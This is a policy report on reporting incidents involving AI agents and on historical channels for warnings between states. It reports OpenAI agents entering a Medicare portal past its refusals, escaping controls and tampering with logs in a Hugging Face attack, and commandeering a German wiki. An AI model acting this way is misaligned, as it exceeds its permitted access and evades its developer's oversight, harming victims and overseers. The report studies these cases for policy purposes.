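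According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators conducting a thorough inquiry would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Few developers would willingly give outsiders that much access. METR also suggests that narrower investigations could come first, so that the public and other affected parties get the basic facts sooner.

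### Eighty-three days to reach the Australian government

Early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

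Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. (It was still 18 June in San Francisco when the agent broke in, so accounts that mix American and Australian dates give 84.)

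Those 83 days consist of two delays. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, or at least had not written it down. For the next 29 days, it knew but did not tell the Australians. A legal deadline that starts when the company finds out could have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring of the agents while they worked.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare system five weeks earlier, but neither the agency nor, apparently, OpenAI knew. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the defence minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email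 arrived.

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained what its model had been able to read. The same form of report had worked with JFrog in July, but this time OpenAI was telling a government both that it had a flaw to fix and that a foreign company's AI system had been inside one of its computers. The address was poorly suited to reporting an intrusion.

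Nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days checking that the weakness was real, graded the incident as "low" in impact and took the portal offline on 15 September. They told the Signals Directorate the same afternoon. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. One of the minister's staff had suggested briefing the institute partly because people would ask when it had been told.

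Nine days is short compared with 83, but it would be very long in an emergency. The grading was probably reasonable given the facts Services Australia had. An agency that routinely handles break-ins will ask how much data it has lost, and in this case it had not lost much. The agency was not responsible for judging whether an unreleased AI model had acted outside its developer's control, and no procedure referred that question to whoever was.

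Government officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek the company's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. An early private warning can therefore delay the public one if the two sides agree on when to speak.

### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry into AI at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said he now thought it better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

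That last admission is the strongest evidence in these cases for a duty on developers to report. Hugging Face employs people who are good at spotting intruders, but most organisations that an agent might enter do not. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and few are likely to have found out for themselves.

The agent did little damage, but the delay could still have led to harm because the weakness it used stayed open until September, and anyone else could have found it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the usual time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use by an attacker had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is roughly right, an 83-day delay gives a hostile state or a criminal ample time to exploit a weakness.

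Kwon's evidence also shows how much work late discovery involves. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Other developers might not do a similar search, either because they are smaller and can't afford it or because they are less embarrassed.

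### Alarms from employees and testers

In the German wiki case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German website and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks but executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted in a statement on 5 September that such incidents called for more transparency.

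By then the company had known about the Medicare portal for more than three weeks, and it emailed Services Australia five days later. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company under pressure from its own staff and from journalists has less to gain by waiting. Public reporting of the wiki case may have helped the Australians more than any formal rule did.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute also found, through its own tests, unapproved actions by agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Australian news agency AAP reported that Anthropic was asking the institute for more details so that it could investigate. Because the institute ran the tests, a government body knew before the developer, whereas in Australia the developer knew first.

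OpenAI has since adopted its own deadlines. According to a news report that an Australian official quoted in the tabled emails, it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, even the longer period would have ended on 28 August. However, the company decides which category an incident belongs to and can change the deadlines at any time.

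### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

Three laws could require a developer to report such cases. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which both laws define mainly by the very large amount of computing used to train them.

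| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
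| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

The EU counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital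 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments postponing the duties for high-risk systems took effect in July 2026. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

Article 55 gives no number of days. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not include. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

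California's threshold is higher in most respects. A critical safety incident can be the theft or alteration of a model, or a loss of control over one, that results in death or injury. It can also be harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The one kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident arose from internal use, so an incident involving an unreleased model can qualify.

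New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, including by using the term "critical safety incident". The main difference in reporting is the deadline, which in New York is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law.

### How military use falls outside the EU's rules

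Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that their makers or users supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It depends on how the system is used rather than how it was designed, so the Act can cover some uses of a product and exclude others.

Suppose an EU country's navy seized a ship because of a chatbot error like the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese vessel. The navy would have no duty under the Act to report the error, even if people died, because the preamble makes clear that the Act does not cover the military use of civilian products. If a customs service used the same chatbot to pick ships for inspection, the exclusion would not apply, and a serious incident could require a report if the system counted as high-risk.

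A company that sells an AI system for both military and civilian purposes is not fully exempt and still has to comply with the Act. The military exclusion also refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so the developer of the chatbot's underlying model keeps its duties under Article 55. It is unclear whether the developer would have to report a failure during secret military use, and in practice the navy might never tell it what had gone wrong.

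The victim's identity does not affect whether the Act applies. If a company's agent strayed into a defence ministry's network while doing civilian research, the use would still be civilian, so the Act could apply and the intrusion might be reported. If an army's own agent hacked a hospital, Europe's rules might not require a report, because the use would be military.

California has no matching general exclusion for military use. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the US federal government, and a contract for secret military work could well forbid disclosure to a state emergency office.

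### The Medicare case under each law

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in, and none would have required it to tell Australia.

California's law was in force in June and is the easiest to apply. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for a report would be that the agent deceived its developer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's repeated refusals, but those barriers were Services Australia's, not OpenAI's. No public account suggests that the agent misled OpenAI, so the company probably did not have to report the incident to California.

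The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because those agents escaped OpenAI's own controls and tried to tamper with logs. A hacking test does not obviously count as a test designed to provoke deception of the company running it. If it does not, lawyers could still reasonably disagree about whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so the public may not learn whether OpenAI filed one.

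New York's law will not take effect until January 2027. Its threshold is close to California's, so the law would probably have made no difference to the Medicare case even if it had been in force.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, and an agent that researches medical spending is not obviously high-risk. Article 73 would also have required the report to go to the member state where the incident took place, and this one took place in Australia. The duty for general-purpose models was in force, but OpenAI was still evaluating the unreleased model, and the Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's critics could argue that an agent operating on live government websites was in those conditions.

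Even then, the break-in would have to count as serious. It caused none of the four harms listed in the Act, unless the agent breached EU law on fundamental rights, which would be hard to argue in a case involving statistics in Canberra. The code of practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. But Services Australia rated the impact as low and Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy, so OpenAI could have defended a decision not to report it.

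The deadlines would have helped if the thresholds had been lower. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the European code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, all at least two weeks before the email to Services Australia. However, the reports would have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels and Sacramento. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government, and the AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a suitable agreement, but neither law requires them to do so. The reporting provisions also do not require the developer to warn the organisation that its agent has broken into.

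The laws have this gap because lawmakers were mostly thinking of a regulator that supervises a company and protects its own public. When an intrusion crosses a border, that regulator does not answer to the victim. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is one attempt to deal with this problem between governments.

### Australia's plan for direct notice

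Australia has chosen to place a duty to report on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would already tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties.

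The recommendations are worded more cautiously than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. It has not published the review's findings or decided how long companies would have to report. It expects national standards due by the end of 2026 to set out a proper way to notify it.

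The proposed trigger is wider than California's or Europe's, because misaligned behaviour could be reportable without any death or large loss. It would almost certainly have covered the Medicare case. The review also recommends that the government look for ways to encourage near-miss reports, for instance with protections modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. It also suggests exploring a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company that reports promptly might then be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, so the protections would need to be firm, as they are for American pilots who report their own mistakes.

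Direct notice would be faster than notice passed through a chain of regulators, but it becomes harder to manage as more countries adopt it. OpenAI has had to contact more than 100 organisations. If every affected country had its own form, threshold and deadline, the company would have to locate each victim and then satisfy dozens of authorities while its engineers were still trying to contain the agents. A short common notice could reduce that burden. It would need to include little more than whose agent entered which system, when, and whether the activity has stopped. OpenAI had most of that information about the Medicare portal by 12 August.

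To make sure someone reads these notices, however good they are, Australia could name a single office that is staffed at all hours and knows which agencies to call. Such an office would have prevented the problem of the unread inbox and most of the nine-day delay that followed. Australia could set it up without an agreement with OpenAI or new powers over foreign companies.

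## Warnings between rival states at sea, by hotline and after nuclear accidents

Proposals for AI alerts between states borrow from arrangements that rival states made for warships, missiles and nuclear reactors. Some of these arrangements worked under pressure, but others failed in the emergencies they were meant for, because nobody answered a call or a warning went to the wrong office and was not passed on.

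### The collisions that led to the 1972 agreement

In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while it was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier's operations. The next year a Soviet bomber flew low over the carrier USS Essex, turned to make another pass and crashed into the sea, killing its crew. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes both cases and explains that the two governments worried that sailors could die in a collision, a minor scrape could set off a political crisis, or a captain could mistake a manoeuvre for an attack and open fire. A government that loses a bomber near a rival's carrier also has to decide whether to believe that the crash was an accident.

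Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968. Moscow accepted only in November 1970, around the time a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier Ark Royal (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow agreed. Earlier clashes between aircraft had involved a few planes under constant direction from the ground. At sea, large fleets now met all over the world, and a collision could draw in every ship nearby before anyone in Moscow or Washington heard of it. Soviet ships and aircraft had also begun to spy on American forces much as the Americans spied on theirs, so both sides had crews to protect. Relations were improving as well.

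During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter privately mentioned another motive, which was that Soviet admirals worried some of their young captains lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill to operate close to the US Navy. A state can therefore want an agreement because it doubts its own forces as well as its rival's, and a government unsure how its AI systems will behave could have the same motive.

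### Rules, signals and a yearly review

Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept the work away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules require ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near each other. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. A protocol added in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military vessels.

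Captains in the two navies signal to each other on the spot what their ships are about to do. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies send information through the naval attachés at their embassies, then discuss the year's cases at an annual meeting. The meeting is the equivalent of a small AI incident repository open only to the two navies, each of which can change what its own forces do.

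Neither navy has to reveal how its ships or weapons work to do any of this. Before the first review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets and be completely honest. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Weinel then met his Soviet counterpart, whose luggage had gone missing, and told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

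Smith notes that the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines. It also sets no minimum distances in metres, so a captain and the crew being watched may disagree about what distance is safe. Russian officials have complained about this omission, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

### The agreement under strain

The best evidence for the agreement comes from periods when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American ship Harlan County was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. American officials considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser at the Pentagon, M.J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could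 call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. Cifrino won the argument, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings that usually came with the talks.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and the Soviet navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets stopped when told to "cut it out". At the next review, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly.

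Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because it was the only Soviet service with such a relationship with its American counterpart. Soviet naval officers therefore had something of their own to lose if the agreement collapsed. That incentive would be hard to reproduce in an AI channel run by diplomats who have no control over the engineers or units that cause the incidents.

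### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Writers on confidence-building measures often say that incidents fell sharply after 1972. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the first decade but gives no figures. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, as saying in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was in a position to know, but he headed one of the two navies whose success he was describing, and the quotation includes no yearly counts.

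*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), makes the stronger claim that the agreement dramatically reduced the risk. Lehman's remark supports at most a fall in incidents. The risk of war also depends on how serious the remaining incidents are and how leaders respond to them, and nobody has measured that.

Even the fall in incidents has other possible causes. Redden and Saunders report a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement existed, and attribute it partly to American statements of concern. Incidents rose again in 1970, so the agreement followed a bad period, and fluctuating numbers tend to fall after a peak regardless of what governments do.

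Changes in technology and deployment also affect how many incidents occur. In the air, incidents had already fallen sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working, because the United States needed to send fewer planes along Soviet borders, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018). At sea, Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several quiet years after 1972, followed by changes in American strategy that brought the fleets into closer contact. Those years may have been quiet partly because the ships met less often. A count of incidents per encounter would help settle this, but none of these accounts gives one.

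Détente, the improvement in US–Soviet relations in the early 1970s, is the most obvious rival explanation, but the better conduct at sea mostly outlasted it. The two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements at the Moscow summit, and leaders who wanted good relations could have told their navies to behave without a treaty. If détente alone had produced the better conduct, that conduct should have ended after the invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet conduct did get worse around the Harlan County, but Winkler found that both sides' forces, with small exceptions, remained correct and professional through the tensions of the 1980s. Lehman made his remark about the low frequency of incidents several years after détente had ended.

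Specific changes in behaviour are more persuasive than the total. At a news conference in 1983, Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. In both cases the complaint reached officers who could fix the problem. This evidence comes from participants, but it is about as good as the evidence for incident reporting in most hospitals.

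The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ships in the Black Sea, where the United States was challenging Soviet claims to territorial waters. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Still, the two navies kept meeting. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), they held their annual review in May 2021 after missing a year because of the pandemic.

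Sceptics could reply that navies accept only rules that barely constrain them. In *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a note for the research organisation RAND, Lacy (1991) argues that naval confidence-building measures are usually either manageable but marginal, or unacceptable. He was mainly discussing later Soviet proposals, such as closing areas of sea to American forces, which would have hurt one side far more than the other. The 1972 agreement probably made encounters safer because it required so little. Neither navy had to stop spying on the other, and both wanted their crews back alive.

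### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to encode, send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it began working that August. It originally used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave each side an exact text to translate and time to think before replying. Operators have tested the link every hour, so both sides learn of a fault before they need the link.

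The first known use of the hotline in a crisis came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Three days later Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty off the Egyptian coast, killing 34 people. President Lyndon Johnson ordered carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet ships were nearby, and American warplanes flying towards Egypt could have looked as if the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

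This case is very close to what people want from an AI alert. The short message named the event, the response and its purpose, and it arrived while the other side could still have misread the flights. Nobody can show that the Soviets would have misread them without it, but Johnson gave up almost nothing by sending it, and it reached the Egyptians through the one government they were likely to believe.

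Two days after the attack on the Liberty, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, including military force, unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter sent a sharp protest over Afghanistan, but the Soviet troops stayed. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it cannot settle a disagreement between governments that already understand each other.

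In 2013 the United States and Russia also agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already handled arms-control notices around the clock. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but its effect is unclear, partly because Russia denied responsibility. Any alert about an attack by an AI agent would face the same problem if the receiving government refused to admit that the agent was its own.

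### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. That year their defence departments also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Redden and Saunders describe it as vaguer than the US–Soviet agreement and lacking that agreement's detailed rules of the road. The Americans wanted it to produce procedures for captains and pilots, while the Chinese treated it as a place to discuss larger political and military issues.

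The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China had its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea and the two collided. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried for hours to reach senior people in Beijing, who did not take the calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the agreement appears to have contributed nothing to preventing or resolving the incident. Contacts between the two militaries then stopped for more than a year.

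A dedicated line between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. It was tested in February 2023, when a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The case in some ways resembled an AI incident, because a machine had apparently gone where its owner said it should not be. Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course and expressed regret, but only after the Pentagon had announced its presence. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, and an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

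China's best chance to send a useful message was before the Pentagon's announcement, and it missed it. If the balloon really was off course, admitting this early would have done China little harm and might have been believed. The same explanation sounded like an excuse when China gave it after Washington's public accusation.

Better telephone links would not have solved either case. Redden and Saunders argue that the United States and China had enough rules at sea and enough shared practice in the air, and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and it harasses ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier. A reliable way to manage accidents would make those missions safer and reduce the pressure on Washington to stop them. On this view, refusing to answer can be deliberate policy.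 Chinese officers may also simply hesitate to speak before the political leadership has decided what happened.

An agreement limited to armed forces can also miss civilian vessels, as the harassment of the American survey ship Impeccable showed in March 2009. Someone on the Chinese side lit up the ship's bridge at night, which the US–Soviet agreement forbids, and trawlers with civilian crews manoeuvred close to it. Griffiths thinks the trawlers were acting under official direction, but their civilian crews made it easier for Beijing to distance itself from them. Such an agreement would similarly miss an AI agent run by a private company.

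UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* presents a law journal's case against copying the 1972 model. The journal argues that China's behaviour in the South China Sea is already inconsistent with the spirit of such an agreement, and that international collision rules now cover much of what it would regulate. Some arrangement is still clearly needed. In *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in the Asia-Pacific*, Strating found 20 incidents between militaries in open-source news from 2010 to 2022, most of them between the United States and China. The real number is probably higher because the count relies on news reports.

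China also suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They were still suspended when the balloon arrived, and resumed only in 2024. In 1980, by contrast, the Pentagon kept its review with the Soviets despite their invasion of Afghanistan, because it needed a place to raise complaints. If either side can suspend an AI channel as a punishment, the channel will tend to be closed when it is most needed.

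### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected their own plant, then worked out from the wind that the material had come from the Soviet Union. When they asked Soviet officials, the officials at first denied knowing of an accident. Soviet television broadcast a brief statement that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. By then people in several countries had been going outdoors and eating fresh food for two days without knowing of any reason to take precautions.

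Governments responded within five months by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1986. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature, time and location of the accident. Details such as the assumed cause, the weather and the expected spread of the material follow as they become available. Each party to the convention names a contact point that is available at all hours.

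The design solves several problems that appeared in OpenAI's dealings with Australia. The duty to notify begins when a release is likely, so officials need not wait for proof of harm. They can send facts in stages, the notice goes to those who could be harmed, and someone is on duty to read it.

The convention covers more military activity than the EU's AI Act. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes the reactors of warships and military bases. Nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities and activities that create a duty to report. Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so for accidents with nuclear weapons. This compromise got them to accept the treaty, but it left the reporting of the most secret cases to their goodwill.

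Two later events suggest that states can stay silent about some nuclear accidents. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible and no state admitted a release. In August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five nuclear specialists. American officials concluded that it involved the reactor of a nuclear-powered missile, while Russia described the device as an isotope power source. Neither case created a clear duty to notify, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger anyone. This threshold exempts governments from reporting trivial leaks, but it also allows them to hide accidents that outsiders want to understand.

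Evidence that the convention has reduced harm is therefore thin. Its strongest support is that radioactive material drifts across borders and foreign instruments detect it, so a government that stays silent risks exposure within days, as happened to the Soviet government in 1986. An AI agent leaves no comparable physical trace. Services Australia learned of the intruder in its Medicare portal only when OpenAI emailed it. A notification duty copied from the nuclear convention would be much easier to evade unless victims, cloud providers or outside evaluators could also detect the incidents.

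### A warning that stopped in Moscow

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries the previous month, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a multi-stage rocket rising from the Norwegian Sea area, much like a missile fired from an American submarine, and raised the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Russian officers watched the rocket head away from their country, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

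Writers disagree about how dangerous the episode was. It happened at a calm time, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had political reasons to dramatise it. But communication clearly failed. Norway did what a notifying state should do by sending an accurate, early warning to the right government. The warning then failed inside that government, like the American analyst's note about the school in Minab and the early alerts at OpenAI.

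The radar crews needed the information at their screens, close to the time of the launch, so sending more notices to the same office would not have helped. A resilient arrangement would send a second message by a different route shortly before the event and require the operators, not only the ministry, to confirm receipt. Regular drills would show whether the message gets from the embassy to the person who has to decide. Independent evidence is also essential, because any message can be lost. In 1995 the rocket's trajectory eventually reassured the radar crews. An official watching an AI agent move through a government network would have no such trajectory to follow, so a confirmed message would be more important.

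In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where people who understood both countries' data would exchange information about missile launches. Although both governments agreed in principle that they needed to warn each other, disputes over matters such as taxes and liability delayed the centre, and it never opened.

### How much these precedents can prove

People remember these few cases because something dramatic happened. Routine notices rarely enter the literature, whether they prevented nothing or quietly prevented a panic. Supporters of confidence-building measures cite the attack on the Liberty and the 1983 protest, while critics cite the calls that Beijing did not answer.

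The absence of war between the superpowers is only weak evidence that the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked. Suppose that such incidents had a 1% chance each year of starting a war between them, and that the agreement halved it. The chance of going 50 years with no such war would be about 61% without the agreement and 78% with it. Halving the risk would be an enormous achievement, but peace would have been the likely result either way.

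Incidents are far more common than wars, so they may allow a better comparison. Twelve NATO members signed agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, but not all at once. Britain signed in 1986, 14 years after the United States. Researchers could check whether Soviet crews behaved better towards a navy after it signed than towards navies that had not yet signed, much as economists compared American states with and without breach-disclosure laws. They would need each navy's logs of both encounters and incidents, and would have to allow for the end of the Cold War, which improved behaviour towards everyone.

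Failures of a warning channel, such as Chinese officials not taking a call or radar crews never receiving a letter, are easier to establish than successes, because showing that a channel prevented a crisis requires judging what would have happened without it. Governments that set up a channel for AI incidents will probably never know how many crises it averted, but they can send unannounced test messages to find out how long it takes to reach an official who understands the warning and has the authority to act on it.

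## Proposals for red-flag alerts about AI between states

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways for states to warn each other about dangerous AI events, under names such as "incident notification" and "early warning". They explain fairly well why a warning would be useful, but give much less detail on who would write it, what it would contain and how the receiving state would know it was genuine.

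### From rules for drones to a binding treaty

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made one of the earliest proposals, an "international autonomous incidents agreement." It would set rules for how drones and other autonomous systems behave near a rival's forces, especially at sea and in the air. States could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult about concerns, possibly over a hotline.

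The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea was one model for these proposals. Another was prize law, the rules that European states developed for wartime encounters between ships that were out of their governments' reach. Prize law covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to a captured ship's crew. A drone without a radio link is also out of its government's reach and has to act on instructions it received before it left.

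Rules about outward behaviour are much easier to check than rules about code, as Horowitz and Scharre point out. The best rules also hurt whoever breaks them. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. But such rules can collapse, as prize law did in the First World War, when submarine crews stopped following it because they would have had to surface and expose themselves to attack. A rule that drones must always broadcast their position would probably fail in the same way once a war began.

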